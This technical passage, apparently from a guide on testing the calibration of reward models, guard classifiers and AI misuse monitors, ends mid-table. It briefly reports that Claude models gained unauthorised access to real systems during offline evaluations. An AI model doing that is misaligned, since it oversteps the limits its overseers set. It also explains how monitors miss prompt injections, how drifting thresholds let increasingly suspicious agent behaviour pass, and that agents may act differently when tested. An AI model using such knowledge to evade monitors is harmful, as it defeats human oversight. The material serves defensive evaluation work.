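The 50% prediction is still right for a randomly chosen annotator, so a reliability diagram wouldn't show a problem either. But the reported uncertainty is too small, even for the population as a whole. The model treats the 2,000 labels as independent, although the 20 labels from each annotator are nearly all the same. The estimate depends mostly on how many of the 100 annotators come from each group, and its real standard error is 0.18, four times the reported one. The 90% intervals would contain the population's true margin only about 32% of the time.

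A posterior predictive check can expose this. It asks whether data simulated from the fitted model look like the real data:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior for the real labels.
2. Simulate a new label for every comparison in the training data, keeping track of which annotator made it.
3. Count how often each annotator chose A, and compute the standard deviation of these counts.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and compare the results with the same statistic for the real labels.

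In the example, the simulated standard deviations would mostly lie between 1.9 and 2.6, because each simulated annotator chooses A about 10 times out of 20. The real standard deviation would be about 9, because the real annotators choose A either about 19 times or about once. But a check based on the overall share of A would pass, because that share is 50% in both the real and the simulated labels.

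The developer also needs several labels from each annotator and a record of who made each label, which many preference datasets leave out. If each annotator labelled only one pair, the labels would look like coin tosses whether the annotators formed two opposed groups or one indifferent group. Collecting ten labels for each pair from ten different annotators wouldn't help, because the number choosing A would still vary exactly as it does for ten coin tosses.

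A tester can detect some false assumptions without that record. Suppose that 20% of annotators choose at random. The rest prefer A to B and B to C with a margin of 2 each, and A to C with a margin of 4. Overall, 80% of annotators then prefer A to B, and 80% prefer B to C. Bradley-Terry adds the margins that correspond to these two shares and predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. The real figure is 89%, because the random annotators still choose C half the time. A tester can look for such gaps by comparing predicted and observed frequencies for the pairs with the largest margins.

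Posterior predictive checks test a model on the same data used to fit it. Säilynoja and colleagues warn that this can make the results too favourable, especially for flexible models. Fresh human labels avoid the problem. In the example with blunt and gentle answers, the tester could ask ten new annotators to label 20 pairs each. If everyone had a margin near 0, 96% of annotators would choose A between 6 and 14 times. If the annotators came from the two opposed groups, almost none would, so even this small sample would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

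Fresh labels can't reveal a bias that all annotators share, even if more annotators are added. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* points out that a simulator can reproduce the real data and still give biased estimates of the quantity of interest. Similarly, if all annotators, old and new, favour long answers, a Bradley-Terry model can match their choices perfectly and pass every check described here. Its margins would then measure what annotators like. A developer who wants the margins to measure correctness has to test them against something other than annotators' labels, such as the results of running the code in each response.

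## Evidence of overconfidence when the data change

A reward model can pass every test described so far on one set of cases and then be used on different ones. Users ask about new subjects or write in other languages, attackers look for wording that a guard misclassifies, and training changes the language model whose responses the reward model scores. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is later used on.

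Shift has a reputation for making models overconfident. For reward models and monitors the evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from ECE and similar measures of single probabilities, not from the coverage of intervals. It helps to know what an ECE implies about average confidence. If confidence is above accuracy in every bin, then

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

A shift therefore makes such a model more overconfident only if accuracy falls by more than confidence does.

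### Translated and scrambled text

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested one small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries. The prompt was the text to summarise, and the model had to pick the summary that raters preferred. The researchers then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

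| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The last column assumes that the model was overconfident in every bin. If it was, translating the summaries lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points but its confidence by only about 1 point. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by almost 6, so calibration improved.

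LeVine and colleagues also randomly inserted, deleted or replaced increasing numbers of words. Light scrambling of the summaries had much the same effect as translation. Under heavy scrambling, confidence also fell sharply, and the ECE ended up lower than on clean text. This lower ECE doesn't show that the model is useful, because when both summaries are gibberish, a model can be calibrated by giving each a 50% chance without distinguishing between them. The researchers acknowledge that the original labels may no longer apply to such text.

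Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence less than expected. This suggests that the model largely ignored the text being summarised when it judged the summaries.

They also tried to detect the shift from the two rewards alone, using the score −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)). The score correctly ranked a familiar case against one with translated summaries 73% of the time, and against one with translated prompts 63% of the time. But adding 10 to both rewards lowers this score by 10 without changing the preference probability. The method can work only if training happens to fix this arbitrary added constant consistently, so a developer can't assume it will work for another reward model.

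These results come from one model and one dataset, and machine translation introduces its own errors. The finding that changed responses do more damage than changed prompts is plausible, but it needs to be replicated on current reward models.

### Harder problems and different solvers

The evidence is stronger for process reward models, because a checker provides the ground truth and a second group has analysed the same data. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on six language models' partial solutions to problems from MATH500 and the much harder AIME. Ma and colleagues later recomputed the errors from the published dataset. In the table, the success rate is the share of single attempts that reach the right answer. Each pair of figures gives MATH500 first and AIME second.

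| Solver | Success rate | ECE, Park and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23%, 0.4% | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47%, 2.7% | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.39, 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70%, 9.3% | 0.16, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80%, 8.9% | 0.10, 0.35 | 0.17, 0.56 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67%, 7.8% | 0.13, 0.48 | 0.21, 0.77 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76%, 14% | 0.11, 0.51 | 0.19, 0.77 |

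These errors are mostly overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates account for 97% of the squared error that Park and colleagues measured, compared with 71% on MATH500. Their histograms show a cluster of errors close to 1, which come from partial solutions that scored almost 1 although hardly any of their completions succeeded.

If partial solutions succeed about as often as whole attempts, adding the success rate to the ECE gives a rough average score. In the first analysis, the average score for Llama-3.2-1B falls from about 0.50 on MATH500 to 0.24 on AIME, roughly in line with its success rate. For R1-Qwen-7B, the score falls only from about 0.87 to 0.65, while the success rate drops by 61 points. This is probably because the weaker solver makes visible mistakes on hard problems, while the stronger one writes plausible steps that don't lead to the answer.

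The weakest solver's ECE on AIME falls slightly in one analysis and rises in the other. Different bins can explain at most part of this, because the Brier scores, which don't use bins, also differ (0.24 and 0.35 for this solver on MATH500). The two groups must have used different scores or different partial solutions. ECE rises sharply for the four strongest solvers in both analyses, but the thousands of partial solutions come from fewer than 100 AIME problems, so they are far from independent.

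Park and colleagues also measured how this overconfidence affects accuracy. They used the formula from the first section to decide how many solutions to sample, with a target of 99% and a maximum of 64. The process reward model estimated the chance of success from the question alone. On MATH500, the program sampled an average of 1.04 solutions per question, so the estimate was at least 99% for nearly every question. Llama-3.2-1B answered 23% of questions correctly, no better than with a single attempt, whereas choosing the best of 64 solutions gave 48%. After the researchers recalibrated the scores, the program sampled about 41 solutions per question and reached 46%.

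A change of solver can cause overestimates without any change in the problems. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, from October 2026, writes the error in a score r as

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

where q₁ is the chance of success for the solver that produced the training labels and q₂ is the chance for the solver now in use. The first term is the reward model's own error. The second is positive whenever the new solver is weaker, and no amount of training data from the old solver will reduce it.

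The paper tests this on problems with images. With the original solver, errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger for a geometry dataset left out of training. With a weaker solver of 2 billion parameters, the scores were too high even on familiar problems, and the bias grew on unfamiliar ones. That last comparison mixes the two terms, because the researchers measured only q₂ there. Separating them would have required running the original solver on the same partial solutions.

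Difficulty isn't the only influence on calibration error. In the same paper, an ordinary process reward model had an ECE of 0.32 on MathVision, where the solver gets 30% of questions right, and 0.15 on MathVista, where it gets 66% right. But the ECE was 0.27 on MMStar, where the solver also gets 66% right. Reporting a distribution doesn't by itself correct a mean that is too high. A model that outputs a Beta distribution, using the method of Li and colleagues, had a higher average ECE than the ordinary model on all four test sets, although the gaps were often within the variation between training runs.

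### Safety classifiers on new benchmarks and adversarial prompts

In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Most of the verdicts it plots had confidence above 90%, and even the lowest average expected calibration errors were 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses.

Calibration error varied widely between datasets, and different guards did worse on different datasets. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68% on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench, while WildGuard had 34% and 6%. Part of this variation comes from changes in base rate, which the next section covers. Llama-Guard2's ECE also varied with the language model that wrote the responses, from 6% for one model to 39% for another, though some of these groups of responses may be small enough for chance to explain part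 of the range.

The paper's most striking result concerns adversarial prompts, which attackers write to get round a model's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on them but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines two measures, the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches and the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + errors)

where TP is the number of harmful prompts caught and the errors include both misses and false alarms. This looks like a guard that is usually right but wildly overconfident, which is arithmetically impossible. An F1 of 92.8% means about 0.155 errors for each harmful prompt caught, so the guard can have been wrong on at most 0.155/1.155, or 13.4%, of the prompts. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. At least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from verdicts in which the guard had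 too little confidence, unless the researchers computed the two figures from different outputs. The result may show poor calibration under attack, but it doesn't show overconfidence.

Newer guards have not clearly solved the problem. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard on seven benchmarks kept out of their own guard's training. That is close to the best average for prompts in 2024, although the benchmarks differ. They also revealed prompts to several guards one word at a time. In one example, the reported probability of harm jumped when "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. A guard that depends on such phrases will be confidently wrong on data where they no longer indicate harm.

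A detector can also have a low overall ECE and still miss attacks with high confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes a detector of malicious instructions in documents whose ECE was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

### Training on a reward

Calibration can also change because the model changes. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users who are wrong. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus for confident language. As a control, Sahoo gave a second copy ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.

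On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. On a smaller set of 800, it was 0.101 for the original and 0.107 for the sycophantic model. Each ECE on the larger set has a 95% interval about 0.05 wide, and a difference at least as large as the 0.006 between the original and sycophantic models would arise by chance 38% of the time. After the same correction method was applied to both models, the sycophantic model had a lower ECE (0.042) than the original (0.060).

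"Collapse" is the wrong word for this result, because Sahoo describes the effect as not statistically significant and uses the word for the state the trend points towards. But the experiment doesn't rule out a large effect. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and 750 training steps may have done little to change that. The test questions also had no user pushing for a wrong answer, the situation in which one would expect sycophancy to matter.

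*CALIBER* (2026) gives better evidence that rewards can damage calibration. In one comparison, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues trained two language models on mathematics, rewarding correct answers but not honest confidence. On new mathematics problems, the smaller model's ECE rose only from 0.208 to 0.211. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.42 to 0.61, and the larger model's rose from 0.25 to 0.40, although both models answered slightly more questions correctly. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed most of this damage.

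### Calibration that carried over

The main result of *CALIBER* is evidence to the contrary. In this method, the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with the success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is correct. The training data were again only mathematics problems. The table gives ECEs for the second estimate before and after this training.

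| Test set | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.137 → 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.248 → 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.298 → 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.887 → 0.399 |

Training reduced the calibration error on every test set, including the three unlike the training data. The larger model's error on GPQA after training was 0.025, about what a calibrated model would show by chance with 2,400 independent answers in ten equal bins. But both models were still badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where they answered about 5% of questions correctly. The larger model's average confidence there fell from roughly 92% to 45%, which is still about nine times its accuracy.

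In another experiment, Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets of the two estimates. For the smaller model, the swap barely changed the ECE on mathematics (0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without) but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.30 to 0.53. Two models that look equally calibrated on familiar data can therefore differ greatly after a shift, so developers need to test on the particular shift they care about.

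*RL-ARC* (2026) presents another method for training reasoning models to be calibrated, and it also reports lower calibration error on unseen tasks. On those tasks, its model gave low or middling confidence to more answers than models trained with earlier methods did.

Corrections fitted after training can be less reliable when the data change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a correction on one group of languages or subjects and tests it on another. When the language changed, its main version had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. A second version did well on familiar data but was worse than no correction when fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another.

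All these results concern language models that judge their own answers, so they show that calibration can survive a change of subject, but not that a reward model or guard will stay calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older image classifiers went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as images became less familiar. Current ones tend to be underconfident on familiar images, and unfamiliar images move them less far toward overconfidence, so they end up well calibrated or only slightly overconfident. A classifier's calibration after a shift therefore depends on its initial error as well as the size of the shift.

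### Selecting the highest reward

Best-of-n selection shifts the data even when the prompts and the language model stay the same. The highest-scoring response is likely to be good, but the reward model is also likely to overrate it.

Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt follow N(0, 1), and the reward model adds an independent error from N(0, 1) to each. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has a score that averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.50. True reward and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of this average. The response's true reward therefore averages about 1.25, and its score overstates the true reward by about 1.25 on average.

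A plain 90% interval, the score plus or minus 1.645, contains the true reward for 90% of randomly chosen responses, but for only 69% of responses chosen because they scored highest out of 16.

The correct posterior for the true reward given a score s is N(s/2, 1/2), as in the toy model from earlier sections. Its 90% intervals keep their coverage for the selected response, no matter how many responses it is selected from. This is because the selection depends only on the scores. The posterior already takes the selected response's score into account, and the other 15 scores carry no information about its true reward. Among all responses with a score of 2.5, the true rewards average 1.25 whether or not the response was selected.

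The plain interval comes from the program in the last section that ignored the prior and still passed the usual tests. Its hidden fault becomes a practical problem under selection. A tester can detect the fault by running the selection first and measuring coverage only on the winners.

The guarantee for the posterior holds only when the prior matches the pool of responses. A prior based on varied responses from many sources may be too wide for 16 attempts by the same language model at the same prompt. The last column of the table gives the results when the true rewards in the pool have a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of 1 as in the other columns.

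| Responses sampled | Average overstatement by the winning score | Coverage, plain interval | Coverage, correct prior | Coverage, prior twice as wide as the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| 64 | 1.66 | 50% | 90% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 19% | 90% | 57% |

With the wrong prior, the model looks conservative on random responses and becomes overconfident as selection gets stronger. A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, because training moves the language model's responses away from those the reward model's developers expected.

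Unlike the errors in this example, real errors aren't independent. If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the same response still wins. If it overrates a feature such as length, selection favours the responses with the most of that feature. Copies of the model trained on the same data may share this error.

### Uncertainty penalties under selection

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) tested whether subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward reduces this effect. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained a smaller, 70-million-parameter model on those labels. They used a Laplace approximation to estimate a standard deviation for each of the small model's rewards. They then sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, used the small model to select the best response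 from increasingly large subsets, and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

Without a penalty, the small model's score kept rising with the number of responses, while the gold score rose and then fell. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance improved the gold scores considerably, and the two penalties worked about equally well. An ensemble also did much better than a single model. But the paper cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others in which selection or training exploited all the members of an ensemble at once.

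These results show that the uncertainty was larger for the responses that needed a penalty, but not that it was the right size. The penalty was k times the standard deviation σ, and the researchers tried a range of values for k. Halving every σ has the same effect on the penalty as halving k, so an overconfident model with a large k can choose exactly the same responses as a calibrated one with a smaller k.

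The newer Bayesian process reward model in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* also deliberately lowers its rewards by giving more weight to the lowest-scoring ensemble members. When it chose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy averaged 56.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary process reward model and 54.3% for a majority vote. Its average ECE was 0.19 instead of 0.26. Removing this extra weighting reduced best-of-16 accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is not much more than the variation between training runs. The researchers measured calibration on ordinary solutions, so the improvement in ECE may not hold for the solutions chosen as the best of 16.

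### Which changes raise overconfidence

Selection by a noisy score is the most dependable cause of overconfidence, since it follows mathematically whenever the stated uncertainty doesn't account for the pool of candidates. The next most dependable causes are harder problems for a capable solver and a switch to a weaker solver, both of which led process reward scores to exceed the true chance of success in more than one study. In these cases, the score can't reflect what has gone wrong, because a process reward model receives no information about which solver will finish the solution, and fluent steps look much the same whether or not they lead to the answer.

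By comparison, unfamiliar input predicts overconfidence poorly. In LeVine and colleagues' tests, heavy scrambling and translated prompts lowered the reward model's confidence enough to improve its calibration, but translated summaries made it more overconfident. For guards, new benchmarks and adversarial prompts change the calibration error a great deal, but the direction depends on the guard and on how common harmful content is in the test data.

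## Testing monitors for rare harms

In a monitor's daily traffic, harm may be far rarer than in any benchmark. Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It gives a score of 0.9 to 500 conversations, 50 of them harmful, and a score of 0.00005 to all the others, which matches their actual rate of harm. A reviewer who opens the 500 expects nine in ten to be harmful and finds one in ten. But those 500 make up only 0.05% of the traffic, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.0005 × 0.8, or 0.0004, which looks almost perfect. The tester has to check the highest scores separately, because those are the scores people act on.

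A random audit is a poor way to test a monitor for rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million to find 100 harmful ones, which would take 27 years at 100 conversations a day. Even 100 harmful cases give only a moderately precise estimate of how many the monitor catches. If it flags 90% of harmful conversations, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, the audit will also produce about 1,000 false cases alongside the 100 real ones, so someone needs to check every apparent case a second time.

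### Sampling more of the high scores

The tester can instead review every conversation with a high score and a small random sample of the rest. This example again has a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, but the monitor spreads its scores more widely.

| Score | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful cases found | Weight | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
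| 0.05 to 0.5 | 19,000 | 1,900 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Below 0.05 | 980,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 490 | 0 |

Each reviewed conversation gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of review. Reviewers read a tenth of the middle band, so each harmful case they find there counts as ten. The weighted total is 90 harmful conversations in a million, close to the true 100. Without weights, the estimated rate would be 63 in 4,900, or 1.3%, more than 100 times the true rate.

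A point on a reliability diagram needs no weights if every case in its bin had the same chance of review. Selecting cases by score doesn't change how often the reviewed cases with a given score are harmful, but selecting them by user complaints does, so a tester who uses complaints has to record each case's chance of review and use it to weight the case. Measures that pool all the scores, such as the Brier score or a single rank histogram, always need weights. The cases with a weight of 490 then dominate the result, and the 4,900 reviews are worth only about 2,100 equally weighted ones, nearly all of them harmless conversations with low scores, so it is better to test each band separately.

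This design measures how often alarms are right much more precisely than how many harmful conversations the monitor misses. When a random sample of n cases contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on their frequency is about 3/n. For the lowest band, that is 0.15%, or 1,470 harmful conversations. The audit is therefore consistent with the monitor scoring anywhere from 6% to 100% of harmful conversations above 0.05. The band actually contains ten harmful conversations, and the audit had a 2% chance of including any. Including one would have raised the estimated number of harmful conversations by 490.

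Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger two-stage search. In a few cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to run offline, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

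Catching all four incidents is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still do so 6% of the time. The four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so a method that finds one may be likely to find the others. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Weights can't correct for this omission because they only work for cases that had some chance of review.

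### Correcting for the base rate

Before deployment, the tester may have only a benchmark in which harm is common. If the monitor is calibrated on the benchmark, the tester can convert its scores to a different prevalence:

corrected log-odds = log(s/(1 − s)) + log(π₁/(1 − π₁)) − log(π₀/(1 − π₀))

Here s is the score, π₀ is the share of harmful cases in the benchmark and π₁ is their share in real use. If s is 0.5, π₀ is 10% and π₁ is 0.1%, the log-odds of s, π₁ and π₀ are 0, −6.91 and −2.20. The corrected log-odds are 0 − 6.91 + 2.20 = −4.71, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The same calculation, written in odds, reduced Perspective's 0.9 to 32%.

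| Score, calibrated at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 47% | 8.2% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 47% |

When one case in 10,000 is harmful, harm is more likely than not only if the score exceeds 0.999. A score of 0.99 means an 8% probability of harm and 0.999 means 47%, but a monitor that rounds to two decimal places can't report 0.999. Scores this high are also hard to check directly, because the benchmark would need thousands of cases scored near 0.999 to show whether one in 100 of them is harmless or one in 1,000.

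The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful cases has changed, and that harmful and harmless cases each look as they did in the benchmark. At 10% prevalence, a calibrated score of 0.5 is nine times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. But real traffic might include many novelists and security trainers, whose harmless conversations look alarming. If that makes scores near 0.5 three times as common among harmless cases as in the benchmark, the ratio falls from nine to three, and the probability of harm at 0.1% prevalence is 0.3% instead of 0.9%.

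Staged tests of AI agents may also break the assumption, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than in real use. Harmful cases collected in tests may then not resemble those the monitor must later detect. Reweighting can't fix this if some behaviour never appears in tests.

The tester also needs to know the prevalence in real use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker method, which estimates prevalence from unlabelled cases. The method starts with a guess, corrects every score for that prevalence, uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. When one case in 10,000 is harmful, the average has to be accurate to a few thousandths of a percentage point, which is hard to achieve with scores calibrated on a benchmark. Once the monitor is running, the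 weighted audit is a safer way to estimate prevalence. The audit also makes the correction unnecessary for high scores, because reviewers can see directly that 60 of the 1,000 conversations above 0.5 were harmful.

### Setting a threshold from harmless traffic

A developer can choose a threshold without any harmful examples. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer scores 10,000 harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that 100 of them are above it. The false-alarm rate on new conversations of the same kind will be 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Lower targets need more data. With the same 10,000 conversations, the threshold for a 0.01% target would depend on the highest score alone, and the true rate could easily be as high as 0.03%.

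*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors at a maximum false-alarm rate of 10%. The benchmark has about 6,200 simulated records of an AI agent at work and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, a malicious instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email.

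They report results at a fixed budget because F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms, depends on how common harm is. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.93 when half the cases are harmful. With one harmful case in 10,000, the same monitor has an F1 of 0.002 and raises more than 1,000 false alarms for each harmful case it catches. A 10% budget is therefore far too high for most real traffic.

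A developer can't determine a monitor's catch rate, or how it differs between types of attack, from the scores of harmless conversations alone. One monitor in the benchmark, a language model that reads user messages and tool outputs and reasons step by step, flagged 95% of decomposition attacks within the 10% budget but only 22% of prompt injections.

A monitor may catch an attack but not at a useful moment. For decomposition attacks, Pramod and colleagues counted how often a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For the best monitor running on Google's Gemma 4, this happened in only half of the attacks, mostly because monitors flagged earlier steps that were harmless on their own.

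### When harmless cases share the top score

Some monitors have no usable threshold because the share of harmless records that get the highest score is larger than the budget. Pramod and colleagues call this share the saturation floor. Most of the monitors in the benchmark rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and the researchers average five ratings. If 15% of harmless records get the highest score, any threshold low enough to flag anything will flag at least those 15%.

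| Monitor's instructions | Language model | Attack | AUC | Saturation floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of harmful questions split into parts | Qwen3.6 27B | Decomposition | 0.922 | 13% |
| Examples of an agent's sub-tasks | Gemma 4 26B | Decomposition | 0.907 | 15% |
| Examples of harmful questions split into parts | Gemma 4 26B | Decomposition | 0.839 | 31% |
| Rate the intent of the whole conversation | Gemma 4 26B | Prompt injection | 0.521 | 63% |

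The first two monitors rank harmful records above harmless ones more than 90% of the time, but neither can meet a 10% budget. Most of the main Gemma monitors had the same problem at a 2% budget. Across three designs and both attacks, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold.

The 63% floor arises because the harmless records in the prompt-injection test also contain the malicious instruction, though the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the whole conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it. When the researchers told the same language model to judge only the agent's latest action, it flagged 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% budget.

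Coarse scores also create gaps between the available false-alarm rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a single whole-number rating. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless records, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of attacks. There were only about 130 harmless records, so the true false-alarm rate at a threshold of 10 could be as high as 2.3%.

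A finer scale can help, but more ratings per record won't if the monitor gives a 10 every time. The guard models in the benchmark used the probability of the word "unsafe" as their score, and on decomposition attacks this left few harmless records at the top. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of those attacks within the 10% budget.

Software faults can also cause ties. In one run, a language model used up its output limit on reasoning before it wrote a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. The AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10. Pramod and colleagues recommend reporting the number of distinct scores alongside the AUC, since it can be computed from the existing scores without labels.

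### What random tie-breaking hides

A rank test can check whether harmless traffic still resembles the traffic that the developer used to set the threshold. The tester ranks each new score among, for example, 999 earlier ones. If the traffic hasn't changed, the ranks should be uniform. But with a saturation floor of 63%, about 629 of the earlier scores share the top value and 370 are lower. If the rank counts only lower scores, 63% of new conversations get a rank of exactly 370, and the histogram shows a large spike even when the traffic hasn't changed.

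Breaking ties at random spreads those conversations evenly over the ranks from 370 to 999, so the histogram is flat, as it should be. But if the developer tried to meet a 2% budget by flagging the top 2% of ranks, it would be flagging about 3% of the tied conversations at random, and a harmful conversation with the top score would have the same 3% chance of being flagged as a harmless one. The flat histogram does not reveal this problem, and the AUC also obscures it by counting each tie as half a success.

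Random tie-breaking also hides changes among cases that already have the top score. If those cases became much more alarming, their scores couldn't rise and the histogram would stay flat. With any rank histogram, the tester should therefore also report the largest share of harmless cases that have the same score.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Traffic changes over time, and a fixed threshold may start to produce too many alarms or too few. One solution is to adjust the threshold after every case. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the rule

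new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α)

where e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate and η controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a case without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one case in ten raises an alarm. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

number of alarms = αT + (final threshold − initial threshold)/η

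If the threshold stays within a limited range, the long-run alarm rate approaches 10%, whatever the monitor tracks and whether or not it detects any harm.

Suppose an agent's scores normally have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold starts near 1.28. Over 10,000 cases, the agent's behaviour slowly becomes more suspicious until its mean score is 8, and the threshold rises with it to about 9.28. The formula gives 1,000 + 8/0.05, or 1,160 alarms, a rate of 11.6%. Behaviour that would almost certainly have raised an alarm at the start now usually raises none. In Atarmla's simulation of a drift this large, the alarm rate over a moving window never exceeded 14%. A sudden jump of 4 is easier to notice, but only briefly, because it produces about 80 extra alarms and then the rate returns to 10% even if the scores never come back down.

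These results come from mathematical proofs and simulated scores with normally distributed noise, not from tests of language-model monitors. But the formula for the number of alarms holds for any scores, so it applies to any monitor that uses this rule.

The developer can detect some slow changes by using the right margin of error. After each alarm the threshold rises, which makes another alarm less likely, so the alarm rate varies less than if alarms were independent. Its standard deviation over 800 cases is 0.4 points, whereas the usual formula gives 1.06. A rate of 11.6% is therefore four standard deviations above the target rather than 1.5. Atarmla compared two detectors that raised no false alarms in the simulations. When drift raised the alarm rate by 1.6 points, the detector with the correct margin caught the drift every time, and the one with the usual margin caught it 12% of the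 time. Plotting the threshold is simpler still, because a rise from 1.28 to 9.28 is easy to see.

But the plot doesn't show whether the change is harmful, and Atarmla proves that scores alone can't always settle this. A detector that has to tolerate harmless drift up to some speed can't reliably detect harmful drift up to twice that speed. Harmful upward drift at twice the speed, combined with harmless downward drift, produces the same scores as harmless upward drift.

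Labels can show whether a change in a model's inputs is harmful. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives an example from US census data, where the inputs to a model built for California changed by similarly large amounts in Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao proposes collecting more labels when the inputs change, and raising an alarm only if the labels show more errors. This is faster than labelling one case in every 100, which can leave a change unexamined for 99 cases. But in Cao's experiments, a harmless change in the inputs could make the method request a label for nearly every case, and a monitor's reviewers might not be able to keep up.

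## What to do after a failed test

A failed test may come from a bug, so the developer should rule that out before correcting any outputs. For example, a refitting test may show that a Bayesian last layer reports half the correct standard deviation because the code leaves the weights out of H. Putting the weights back corrects each interval, while doubling every interval would correct them only on average. If the code is correct, the right remedy depends on which output is wrong and whether the error varies from case to case.

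| What the test found | Remedy to try first |
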